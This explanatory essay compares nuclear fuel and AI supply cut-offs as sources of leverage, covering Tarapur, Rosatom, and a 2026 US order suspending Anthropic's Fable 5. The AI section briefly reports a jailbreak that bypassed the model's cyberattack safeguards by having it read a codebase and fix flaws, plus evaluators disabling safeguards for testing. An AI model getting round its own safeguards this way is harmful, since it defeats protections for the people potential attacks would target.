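In a debate in India's lower house on 23 March 1978, Prime Minister Morarji Desai said that the delays had already reduced Tarapur's output, but that India's other nuclear power stations did not need enriched uranium (Lok Sabha, 1978). India had chosen Canadian-type heavy-water reactors for those stations, so an American embargo could close one plant but not the whole nuclear power programme. Desai said he could have had "a copious supply immediately" by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have meant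 accepting the same inspections. He refused to sign, saying, "Even if Tarapur has to close, I am not going to do it."

India also had some leverage. Desai told parliament that the Americans had delayed the fuel but not refused it, so he would keep to the agreement. If they did refuse, India would be free to buy elsewhere and to process Tarapur's used fuel. Processing it yields plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into a bomb. A complete cut-off therefore risked giving India more plutonium, which Congress wanted to keep out of weapons.

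In 1980 the Carter administration argued that two overdue shipments fell within the law's grace period, and the Senate allowed them by two votes. India had received only one of them by the following May, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *India, US likely to part ways on nuclear accord*, and its scientists said they could run Tarapur on a mixture of uranium and plutonium they made themselves. Sarkar (2019), in *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*, writes that by late 1979 Washington had settled on France as a replacement supplier that was neither American nor Soviet. France formally took over in 1982 and did not insist on inspecting India's other plants. When the original agreement expired in 1993, France stopped supplying fuel too, and India turned to China and later to Russia.

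India needed about five years from the first missed delivery to secure a new supplier, and it never accepted the American demand. Desai promised that India would not build nuclear weapons or carry out even a peaceful nuclear explosion, and the country did not test again until 1998. But he had opposed nuclear weapons long before the fuel dispute, so his promise is weak evidence that the threat worked.

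The United States later gave up the demand. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries that Washington had founded in response to the 1974 test, exempted India from some of its export rules. India still had not signed the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. It did agree to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards, but it did so thirty years after the American law and in return for access to the whole world market. By March 2012 the French company Areva had delivered 300 tonnes of uranium to India, while American companies had not begun nuclear trade there, largely because Indian law could make them liable for accidents.

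American pressure worked much better on South Korea. In 1975 Seoul was planning to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. American officials warned that this would endanger the financing and licences for South Korea's next American reactor, as well as the wider alliance, and Seoul dropped the plan in January 1976. South Korea hosted about 40,000 American soldiers and had a hostile neighbour to the north. India had no such alliance to lose, and it got on well with Moscow. The South Korean case is therefore better evidence that military protectors have leverage than that fuel suppliers do.

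### The United States closes its order book

In 1974 the United States was the only country selling uranium enrichment to others on a large scale. The Atomic Energy Commission had told customers who would need their first fuel between mid-1978 and mid-1982 to sign contracts by 30 June. In March its Brussels office reported little interest among Europeans, but many requests followed, including 33 from western Europe, partly because the oil crisis had sped up nuclear programmes there. By GAO's figures, existing contracts and new requests covered reactors with a total capacity of 364,000 megawatts, while the commission's three plants could support about 320,000 at most. On 9 June the commission stopped signing long-term contracts.

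It made exceptions for Egypt, Israel and Iran, because President Nixon had promised them fuel. Officials then had to divide what was left. If they had served customers strictly in order, western Europe would have received one of the 33 firm contracts it wanted and Japan 25 of 27, so they moved five from Japan to France, West Germany and Spain. In the end, 45 foreign requests got only conditional contracts, which depended on American regulators allowing power stations to reuse plutonium as fuel. On 6 August, two days before he announced his resignation, Nixon promised that the United States would supply these customers in any case.

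The commission took no more long-term orders after that, because the administration expected private companies to build the next enrichment plants. None did, and the government did not offer new contracts until the summer of 1978. The shortage had come largely from orders that exceeded what customers needed. William Voigt, who ran the Energy Department's uranium office, agreed at a meeting in 1979 that customers could never have used the fuel as fast as they had ordered it.

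The United States had demanded nothing from its customers, but according to Sarkar (2019), *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, the suspension still raised doubts about American reliability and gave France and West Germany "additional impetus" to master every stage of fuel production and sell the technology abroad. The suspension strengthened the case for plants that Europeans already meant to build. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had agreed to set up Urenco in 1970, and France had started its own enrichment consortium, Eurodif, in 1973. GAO lists the progress of both as a reason why Europeans had shown so little interest in American contracts in March 1974.

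Once those plants existed, customers could leave. They began to do so after the 1978 law, which was a response to India but also made exports to Europe slower and less certain. Shea (1979), in *Staff Meetings with Euratom and DOE Representatives*, told the NRC that foreign customers had ended eight American enrichment contracts since June 1978. Representatives of one customer, the West German utility Badenwerk, travelled to Washington to explain. They liked the product, the price and the terms, but they feared that any of several American agencies might hold up an export licence after a change in politics, and they were willing to pay more for reliable deliveries. They had turned to Urenco and, during the Cold War, to the Soviet Union.

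In NRC's *Proposed Briefing by DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979), the transcript of that meeting, Voigt told the commissioners that American enrichment cost 88.65 dollars a unit and that European suppliers charged 20 to 30 dollars more. He had reason to blame the licensing system, since he wanted the NRC to issue five-year export licences. When a commissioner suggested that the Germans were buying from Urenco to keep it in business, he admitted that their government had put some pressure on them. European officials had told the NRC's staff that the main reason for buying in Europe was unused capacity at its new plants. Fear of an American cut-off was probably only part of the reason, but lower American prices could not overcome it. The Energy Department still had 129 foreign contracts, worth about 13 billion dollars, so most customers had stayed.

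GAO had warned in 1975 that the United States might lose its influence over other countries' nuclear policies as they found other sources of fuel. Countries were also turning to other suppliers for reactors. France's share of the nuclear plants exported to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 per cent in the late 1960s to 18 per cent in the late 1970s, and West Germany's rose from 7.5 to 20 per cent. West Germany also agreed to sell Brazil equipment for enriching uranium, over American objections. Sarkar finds that the United States had few incentives to offer West Germany and did better with France, with which it could make deals.

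### Russia's customers after the invasion

Rosatom appeals to buyers because it offers design, construction, training, fuel and the removal of used fuel together, often with a Russian state loan. Hungary's loan for Paks II, two new reactors at its Paks power station, is worth up to 10 billion euros and covers 80 per cent of the cost. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Rosatom had 73 projects in 29 countries, ranging from working power stations to proposals. Including looser agreements, it had formal ties with 54 countries.

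Siddi and Silvan cite estimates of how much of each customer's electricity will come from Russian-built reactors by 2040. Each estimate is the output of all the reactors that a country has or plans, running at about 80 per cent of their maximum, divided by the country's projected electricity supply. The estimates are upper limits because they count every planned reactor as if Rosatom will finish it. Armenia's figure is 111 per cent because its plans exceed its expected needs.

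| Country | Largest likely share of electricity in 2040 (per cent) | What it has done since February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 42 | Begun building two more Rosatom reactors, and signed Western fuel contracts for its old ones |
| Bulgaria | 37 | Begun to buy Western fuel |
| Belarus | 34 | Decided to add a third reactor to its Russian-built plant |
| Uzbekistan | 20 | Signed the only new construction contract with Rosatom |
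| Bangladesh | 12 | Kept building, and looked for ways to pay Russia despite sanctions |
| Turkey | 6 to 10 | Kept building, but considered South Korea and China for its next plants |
| China | under 1 | Started another Rosatom reactor within a week of the invasion |

The percentages show who built the reactors, but Russia cannot necessarily stop a reactor just because Rosatom built it. A Bulgarian plant running on American fuel counts the same as a Belarusian one running on Russian fuel. Customers may also rely on Russia for more than fuel and electricity. They may need Russian engineers and know-how to keep the plant running, or owe Russia money for decades. Local officials and engineers may have built their careers on the relationship, and ministries may be used to working with Rosatom. These ties give Moscow chances to lobby, spy or reward its friends without mentioning fuel.

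Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe in 2022 but kept sending reactor fuel, and Rosatom publicised its fuel flights to Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. Siddi and Silvan argue that a cut-off would have ruined Rosatom's reputation as a reliable supplier, which it needs to win orders in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, and that customers' stocks would have reduced the impact. The one partial exception since they wrote came in November 2024, when Russia restricted exports of enriched uranium to the United States but still allowed for licensed deliveries. Congress had voted six months earlier to ban imports of Russian enriched uranium.

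The clearest gain for Rosatom came from Hungary. CSIS's *The Geopolitics of Russia’s Civil Nuclear Exports Four Years into the War* (2026) describes how the Hungarian government secured a full exemption from European Union sanctions for Paks II in June 2024 in return for dropping its opposition to restrictions on Russian liquefied gas. Hungary had used its vote in Brussels to protect its supplier. There is no sign that Moscow made any threat, and Viktor Orbán's government was friendly to Russia and wanted the reactors for its own reasons. Dependency may have made the choice easier, but its effect is hard to separate from that of political sympathy.

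Finland left its reactor deal with Rosatom quickly because construction had not started. It had agreed in 2013 to buy the reactor for a site called Hanhikivi, and it cancelled the project in 2022. It still faced litigation.

Countries with working Russian reactors have taken longer to change suppliers. Ukraine relied entirely on Russian fuel until the early 2000s and began testing assemblies from the American company Westinghouse in 2005. Engineers found damage in some of them in 2012, and Westinghouse had to change the design. Ukraine kept buying Russian fuel for eight years after Russia seized Crimea and stopped only after the 2022 invasion.

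The Czech Republic signed contracts with Westinghouse and the French company Framatome in 2022, and Slovakia and Bulgaria began to diversify the following year. They could move faster partly because Ukraine had already shown, through its own slow and expensive switch, that Western fuel worked in VVERs. Rosatom lost its monopoly on fuel for most of the reactors it had built. The exception is its newest design, the VVER-1200, which Hungary is building. Siddi and Silvan found no supplier of fuel for it other than Rosatom's subsidiary as of 2024.

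Most of Rosatom's construction projects have survived. CSIS counted at least 20 units under construction in seven countries in February 2026. Some of the owners have had supply problems caused by Western governments. Sanctions on Russian banks stopped Bangladesh from making its loan payments in the usual way, and in late 2022 it turned away a Russian ship carrying parts for its plant. An American bank froze $2 billion meant for Turkey's plant until Washington granted an exemption in 2025. When Germany delayed an export permit for Siemens components, Rosatom bought replacements in China. A country that depends on one supplier may therefore also be harmed by measures that other governments take against that supplier.

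Other customers have stayed with Rosatom but no longer rely on it alone. Kazakhstan chose Rosatom for its first nuclear power station and a Chinese company for the next two.

After Hungary changed government in April 2026, the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, ordered a review of the Paks II nuclear plant. Digges (2026), in *Hungary weighs breaking with Rosatom as nuclear plant build tests Russian influence*, reports that Hungary has already spent more than 2 billion euros on the project, including about 1.1 billion paid to Rosatom. One expert he interviewed thinks that replacing the contractor would add another five to ten years. The expert also suspects that talk of a break is a bargaining tactic. It could work, because Paks II is the only power station Rosatom is building in the European Union.

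The Paks II contract binds both sides, and the Hungarian government cannot change course alone, the head of the Hungarian project company said in World Nuclear News' *Work programme being planned for next year, as Paks II audit continues* (2026). Rosatom says Hungary has no legal basis for ending the contract, Teraz.sk's *Rosatom* (2026) reported on 30 November. The review is due to finish by the end of the year. Hungary already has fuel contracts with Westinghouse and Framatome for its four old reactors, so it mostly needs time to stop relying on Rosatom there. Leaving Rosatom at Paks II would mean giving up reactors that Hungary has started to build and may still owe Russia for.

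## When AI access can be cut off

If an office relies on a model running on a company's servers, its work with the model stops the day the company cuts off access, whereas a utility with a year's supply of reactor fuel has a year to find another supplier. Other AI arrangements give the recipient more time, depending on which parts of the system the supplier still controls.

| What the supplier provides | How quickly it can stop | What the recipient still has |
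|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to a model | Within hours | Its own records and procedures |
| One version of a hosted model | Usually after weeks or months of notice | A newer version, which may behave differently |
| Rented cloud computing | Within days | Any data and weights it stored elsewhere |
| Chips | From the next shipment | Installed chips, until they fail or become too slow |
| The next release of an open-weight family | At once, by not publishing it | Every version it has already downloaded |

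Companies routinely retire old model versions, and customers can miss the change. A program may request a model by a general name that the company can reassign to a newer version, or it may switch to a second model when the first doesn't respond. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, recommends checking for such settings. Without that check, a hospital that had carefully tested one version could end up using another.

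Cloud providers can cut off other services as well as AI models. In July 2025 Microsoft stopped email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after stopping them. India's government had no say in the American company's decision to apply European rules to an Indian customer.

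Chips that a recipient owns keep working after an embargo, although the maker may stop repairing them or updating their software.

### A downloaded model after a break

A downloaded model is a file, so it works as well after a diplomatic break as before. The recipient can still fine-tune it and give it new documents to consult, but loses the supplier's corrections and new releases. The model's own knowledge ends where its training data ended, so an AI assistant for nurses might keep recommending a drug that the health ministry had since withdrawn, unless someone local gave it the new guidance.

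Meanwhile, better models will appear elsewhere. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey cite an estimate that improved methods alone halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after two years somebody else could train a model as good as the recipient's with an eighth of the computing. The recipient's copy will still work as well as before, and it may be good enough for translating forms or sorting patients for a long time.

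Cyber defence is harder, because attackers upgrade their models too. Within eighteen months, the best public models tested by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company's network to completing more than half of it. A defender who kept the same model throughout would have faced much stronger attackers by the end.

### The June 2026 suspension

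In June 2026 Anthropic's two most capable models were Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed for a limited group of customers. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

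The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular customers. The department can send one without first issuing a general rule. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running. Businesses that used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. According to Lawfare, the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model in service, as opposed to the chips that train one.

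Officials gave no details of their security concern in the letter. Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in this case those meant to keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, describes reports that Amazon had sent the administration an account of a jailbreak that opened up Mythos 5, and that the White House was worried about China getting access to the model. There was also a story that a China-linked group had already gained access. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that this story came from a single source, and that at least one security researcher who saw the jailbreak work regarded it as defensive research.

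Anthropic objected that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no leading developer could release a new model. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this argument. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the danger was.

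On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. The department dropped the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back slightly changed the next day, nineteen days after it disappeared. RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) notes that it would now hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released its new GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

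Washington did not ask any foreign government for anything in return for restoring the models, so it was not using the cut-off as leverage. The cut-off was more like the American decision to stop taking enrichment orders in 1974 than the fuel dispute with India. The foreign customers had not provoked it and had no way to end it.

### What governments said and what they did

The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. G7 leaders met a few days after the suspension and discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the strongest American models. In October, Reiners (2026) observed in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that American controls had only tightened since.

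Reiners thinks that Europeans misread the episode. In this view, officials reacted hastily to a supposed jailbreak with the only tool they had, and a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without ordering some of its most profitable companies to turn customers away. Reiners seems right about the motive, but customers lose access even when the government doesn't mean to coerce them. Woodward and Rogoyski also doubt that the June episode was a one-off. They cite reports that other leading developers have accepted a government right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. They also cite a June executive order that set up a standing review of new models before release.

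In late June the European Union took its most concrete step of the month by joining Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a Western supply chain for AI, after France had dropped its objections. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, travelled to Washington to sign and mainly asked for a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but did not get one. The EU and Canada have since looked at bargaining together and at alternatives to American AI.

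CEPA, the American think tank that published Reiners' article, has also argued that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. Some surely are, but the suspension probably explains little of the change. Use of Chinese models had been rising steeply for well over a year before June. Britain opened its 500-million-pound fund for domestic AI firms in April, and the EU's plan to raise 200 billion euros for AI is older. Stronger evidence of an effect would be governments moving working systems to other models or writing continuity terms into their contracts. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend both, which suggests that few governments had done either by the summer, though they say many organisations already use several suppliers, partly because prices and performance change so often.

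### Chip caps and a Malaysian retraction

Governments worried about losing access to American chips before they worried about losing access to American models. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Under this rule, eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, and countries under an arms embargo could buy almost none. Every other country, including EU members such as Poland and Portugal, faced a default cap on imported computing power equal to about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. The rule also put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control for the first time.

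The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, so nobody knows how much the caps would have hurt. It made deals with individual countries instead. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, got a framework agreement for a five-gigawatt AI campus and in return accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

Malaysia's case looks more like a response to a threat. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced the end of the caps and warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke American export rules. It soon softened the wording. On 19 May, Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, announced a national AI system that would run on 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026 and offer a DeepSeek model. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, cited this as proof that a full package of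 Chinese AI technology had arrived in the region. Within a day, Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei without explaining why.

Malaysia's quick retraction may be weak evidence of American leverage. Its trade ministry described the system as a private company's project that the government had not endorsed, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in the country, so the minister may have announced something that did not exist. If so, Malaysia gave up nothing by retracting the announcement. It did have good reason to avoid a quarrel with the United States, because its fast-growing data-centre industry depended on American chips.

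A chip embargo also loses force once the buyer can get chips elsewhere. In late 2025 the US government allowed Nvidia to sell more advanced chips to China, reasoning that strict limits were giving the market to Huawei. Most countries cannot threaten to switch to a domestic supplier, because they have no equivalent of Huawei and would have to buy from Huawei itself.

### Beijing's controls on exported models

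China also considered restricting foreign access to its best models. In the summer of 2026, its Commerce Ministry discussed the idea with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, three of the country's main developers. The plans covered open-weight models as well as closed ones, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*, so Chinese weights may not remain freely available.

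The ministry published a milder draft on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it covers 23 AI technologies and applies when someone deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad. The draft exempts technology already made public through an open release or an academic paper, and it would simplify licences for open-source exports. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, while the public had until 15 November to comment. An account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration by 22 October. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the account's assurance that AI companies could carry on selling "as usual".

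So far, the Chinese controls add paperwork but leave the gift in place. Kotasthane and colleagues had expected restrictions around late 2028, but China is building a licensing system that could impose them two years earlier. The American order in June stopped people from using a model on Anthropic's servers. Under the Chinese draft, foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and officials want oversight when the technology itself goes to servers abroad, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains. If Beijing refused licences for its best models, foreign users could still rent them from Chinese companies, but a supplier can end that kind of access in an evening.

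Beijing may never cut off other countries' access to Chinese AI, because Chinese companies make money from foreign customers and freely available models have won China a lot of goodwill. But Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* warns that the government's support for open weights is not guaranteed to continue.

### Can a country look after itself?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that full independence is out of reach for nearly every state. The hardware and energy cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI capacity, draws about five megawatts. The United States and China control roughly 90 per cent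 of the computing power used for the strongest models.

Even countries that spend heavily on AI usually have foreign partners. In an index of national AI projects from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, about 70 per cent of projects had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of these partners were American. A government that builds its own data centre to get away from American cloud companies usually fills it with American chips. India has models trained on Indian languages and a new supercomputer, but the United Arab Emirates paid for the supercomputer and the United States supplied its chips. Kenya uses its geothermal power to attract data centres that run on foreign platforms and hardware.

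The cheaper goal is to control how AI runs within the country. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic machines for government and critical services would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning an open-weight model for a national language costs a few million more, and a team able to test and operate such systems costs tens of millions a year. A middle-income country can afford this, but it may take up a large part of a small, poor country's technology budget.

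Others think that open weights already give countries most of what they need. CEPA notes that no government can suddenly ban the use of a model that anyone can copy. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, ranked third in the world at the time on Artificial Analysis' overall index and cost a third as much as Fable 5. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, but Artificial Analysis is an independent tester.

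These positions conflict less than they seem to. Woodward and Rogoyski say that most states cannot train leading models, and advocates of open weights reply that states don't need to. The remaining disagreement is about tasks where a weaker model loses to someone else's stronger one, and the clearest evidence comes from cyber security. British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never ran code of its choosing, while the best closed models did so about twenty times. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. The evaluators had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them than these scores imply.

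A recipient can keep a model that is a few months behind the best, and that is probably enough for most of what donors pay for, such as tutoring, translation and advice to nurses. A ministry that defends a power grid has more to lose if it is cut off from the best models.

Recipients who have the weights of a very large model may still lack the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. At the 30,000 to 50,000 dollars per chip implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's figure for large clusters, one installation would cost about two to three million dollars and serve a limited number of users. Most recipients would rent the computing instead. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees a Chinese strategy of giving the model away, selling everything around it and keeping the customer dependent, which repeats Huawei's approach in telecoms.

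A ministry could be cut off if it hires Alibaba to host Alibaba's model and never learns to run it any other way. But any cloud company with enough chips can host a model with public weights, so a customer who loses one host can take the same model to another. Nobody could do that with Fable 5 in June. Small models are safer still, since a ministry can run one on a single good machine.

### Spreading the risk

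Using both American and Chinese models protects a recipient if either government restricts access, but not if both do. Woodward and Rogoyski advise having at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, plus an open-weight model stored locally, and regularly testing the switch between them. An untested backup is likely to fail when a hospital needs it. A week before the letter to Anthropic, a US presidential memorandum similarly told national-security agencies to use models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

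Washington has also debated restricting Chinese models, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes, and the debate intensified after Kimi K3 appeared. In July a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta defended open weights in a joint statement, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. A ban might bind American firms and perhaps allies. A recipient that downloads models from an American website or runs them on an American cloud could then lose its Chinese backup. This is why Woodward and Rogoyski want states to keep their own copies of the weights and enough machines to run them.

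Neighbours can also share the expense. The EU hopes to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, which no small member could afford alone. Each would be much smaller than Colossus 2, the largest American AI data centre, which has about 550,000 processors. European industry also pays about twice the American price for electricity. The EU would still import the processors, so an American embargo would hit every member at once.

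Governments could instead ask suppliers for promises. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and some remedy if supply stops. They would like these terms written into export packages such as the American one. Suppliers have a reason to agree, since their AI companies earn more and more from foreign customers. But the United States promised India fuel for the whole life of their agreement on Tarapur, and a later act of Congress overrode that promise.

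Allies have doubted such promises before. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Satellite navigation changes slowly, so Europe could catch up once and stay level. But if it trained an AI model to match the best American one, it would have to train another within a year or so to keep up, probably at several times the price.

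## Whether training makes recipients independent

Countries that cannot build a technology can still learn to run, repair and eventually replace it, and those skills make them less vulnerable if the supplier leaves. But training can also increase dependence, because people who have learned one supplier's product tend to choose it again, which adds to the increasing returns that Arthur described.

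To separate the effect of training from that of equipment, researchers need to compare recipients that got the same equipment, some with training and some without, after their supplier stopped helping. The Soviet Union unintentionally created these conditions in China.

### Chinese steel plants after the Soviet experts left

The 156 Soviet projects in China included 20 steel complexes, made up of 304 plants, each a copy of one of 14 Soviet plants. All of them were supposed to get new Soviet machinery, and then Soviet experts were to stay for about three years. The experts would teach engineers mathematics, physics, chemistry and planning, show supervisors how to check quality and schedule work, and train technicians on the machines.

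Almost all the Soviet equipment and training for the Chinese plants arrived late. Fires, floods and railway accidents in the Soviet Union destroyed equipment meant for China. There were few experts, they had to learn to use machines that were new to them too, and their translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. Meanwhile the plants started up with old Chinese equipment. When Moscow recalled its experts and stopped deliveries in July 1960, some plants had machinery and training, some had only machinery, and some had neither. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) followed all 304 plants for four decades, using internal reports that the steel industry's association compiled every year.

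Three of the plants show how much luck was involved. Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were each due to get a copy of the same Volgograd blast-furnace plant. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left in 1957, but a fire wrecked the one for Taiyuan. Experts arrived at Baotou in 1958 and trained its workers, but had to go home before they reached Tangshan. The economist Gardner Clark, who visited in the early 1960s, found Baotou making high-quality steel with systematic checks. At Tangshan, workers were "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and scrapped an enormous amount of what they made. Taiyuan was still using its old equipment.

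| What the plant had by July 1960 | Plants | Steel output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No Soviet machinery or training | 115 | Mostly flat |
| Machinery only | 91 | 12.0 per cent above plants with neither after seven years; no reliable difference after 20 |
| Machinery and training | 98 | Above plants with machinery only by 7.9 per cent after two years, 19.1 per cent after 20 and 48.7 per cent after 40 |

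Productivity, meaning the output that a plant's workers, capital and materials do not account for, followed almost the same path.

These comparisons are fair only if Chinese officials did not steer the experts towards the most promising plants. Giorcelli and Li give practical reasons why the officials could not. Soviet factories had built the machinery for particular plants, the experts knew particular machines, and the translators had learned the vocabulary of a single project. Before the transfers, the plants that later got training had similar output, workforces and access to coal to the others, and output had followed the same trend at all the plants for five years. Managers in a planned economy had reasons to exaggerate their results, but the factories that bought the steel could check how much arrived.

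The experts taught methods as well as the use of machines. Their sampling routine cut the time a plant needed to analyze the chemical composition of its molten metal from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a bad batch during production. Engineers also learned to service furnaces before breakdowns occurred. Plants that received training scrapped less steel than plants that received only machinery, and their customers returned less steel.

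The clearest sign of independence came when the Soviet machinery went out of date in the late 1960s. Steelmakers elsewhere had adopted continuous casting, which turns molten steel straight into slabs and bars instead of letting it set in moulds. The Soviet Union no longer helped China, and a Western embargo cut off the other obvious source of help, so Chinese plants had to manage by themselves. Trained plants were much more likely to install continuous casting than plants that had received only machinery. The machinery-only plants were no more likely to install it than plants that had received nothing. Lack of money does not seem to explain why the untrained plants lagged. A continuous casting furnace cost about 44 million yuan, roughly six years of the profits an average plant could keep at the lowest rate in the records, and trained plants were not allowed to keep a larger share than the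 rest.

Trained plants also bought more selectively after China opened to trade in 1978. Compared with plants that had received only machinery, they imported 17.2 per cent less Western equipment to replace their existing equipment and 20.4 per cent more to add to it. They also exported 33.9 per cent more steel to the West.

Training also benefited other companies. The Soviet programme included 684 smaller plants that were not due to receive machinery or training but traded with the main ones. After the split, those linked to trained plants produced about 20 per cent more than those linked to plants with machinery only, and were 19 per cent more productive. Between 1998 and 2013, after China had begun selling off state companies, related firms linked to a trained plant still did better, but only if they had been privatised or were new private firms. Counties with trained plants had 16.6 per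 cent more private firms than counties whose plants had received only machinery, and 15.6 per cent more technical schools relative to population. Trained plants had opened schools when the Cultural Revolution closed much of the education system, and these probably supplied local employers with engineers for years.

The Chinese record shows that training made equipment far more valuable. But no plant got experts without machinery, so the record offers little evidence about what a course can do for people who return to an office with nothing to practise on.

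### The Italian study that no longer counts

Until recently, a second case seemed to support the Chinese result. Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, examined a Marshall Plan programme that ran from 1952 to 1958. It took Italian managers to see American firms at work and supplied Italian companies with advanced machines. An unexpected budget cut reduced the number of places, so Giorcelli compared the firms that took part with eligible firms that the cut had excluded. Microeconomic Insights' *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run* puts the sample at more than 6,000 firms over two decades. The paper reported that firms whose managers went to America improved for at least fifteen years, while the gains from new machines levelled off.

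The American Economic Review has since retracted the paper, so its results cannot support the Chinese ones. In a separate paper, *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US*, Giorcelli finds that British, French, German and Italian companies in the same American programme claimed productivity gains of 5 to 10 per cent a year. The companies reported these gains themselves, and had some reason to overstate them because the American government sponsored the programme.

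Giorcelli is also the first author of the Chinese study, which uses data from another country. Its data and code are public, so other economists can check it. Until some do, its estimates of what training was worth over 40 years deserve more caution than their precision suggests.

### Host cities half a century later

Other research on the 156 projects is much less favorable. Jin (2023), in *Can Technology Transfers Save Innovation?*, used a 2005 World Bank survey of 12,400 manufacturers in 120 Chinese cities to examine whether firms in the cities that hosted projects went on to invest in research and development. In a simple comparison, firms in host cities were about 6 percentage points less likely to spend anything on research than similar firms elsewhere.

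That comparison could mislead, because planners had picked the host cities for their natural resources, poverty or safety from attack, any of which might affect research by itself. Jin therefore needed an instrumental variable, something that influenced where the projects went but had no other effect on firms' research fifty years later. Jin used distance from Jinmen, a Taiwan-controlled island two miles from the mainland port of Xiamen. Planners in the 1950s expected fighting there and put fewer projects nearby.

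Being one standard deviation further from Jinmen (a typical difference in distance between cities) raised a city's chance of hosting a project by about 17 percentage points and lowered the chance that a firm there did research by about 6 points. If distance affected research only through the projects, hosting a project lowered a firm's chance of doing research by about 35 points (6 divided by 0.17). Jin's figure, from unrounded numbers, is 36.

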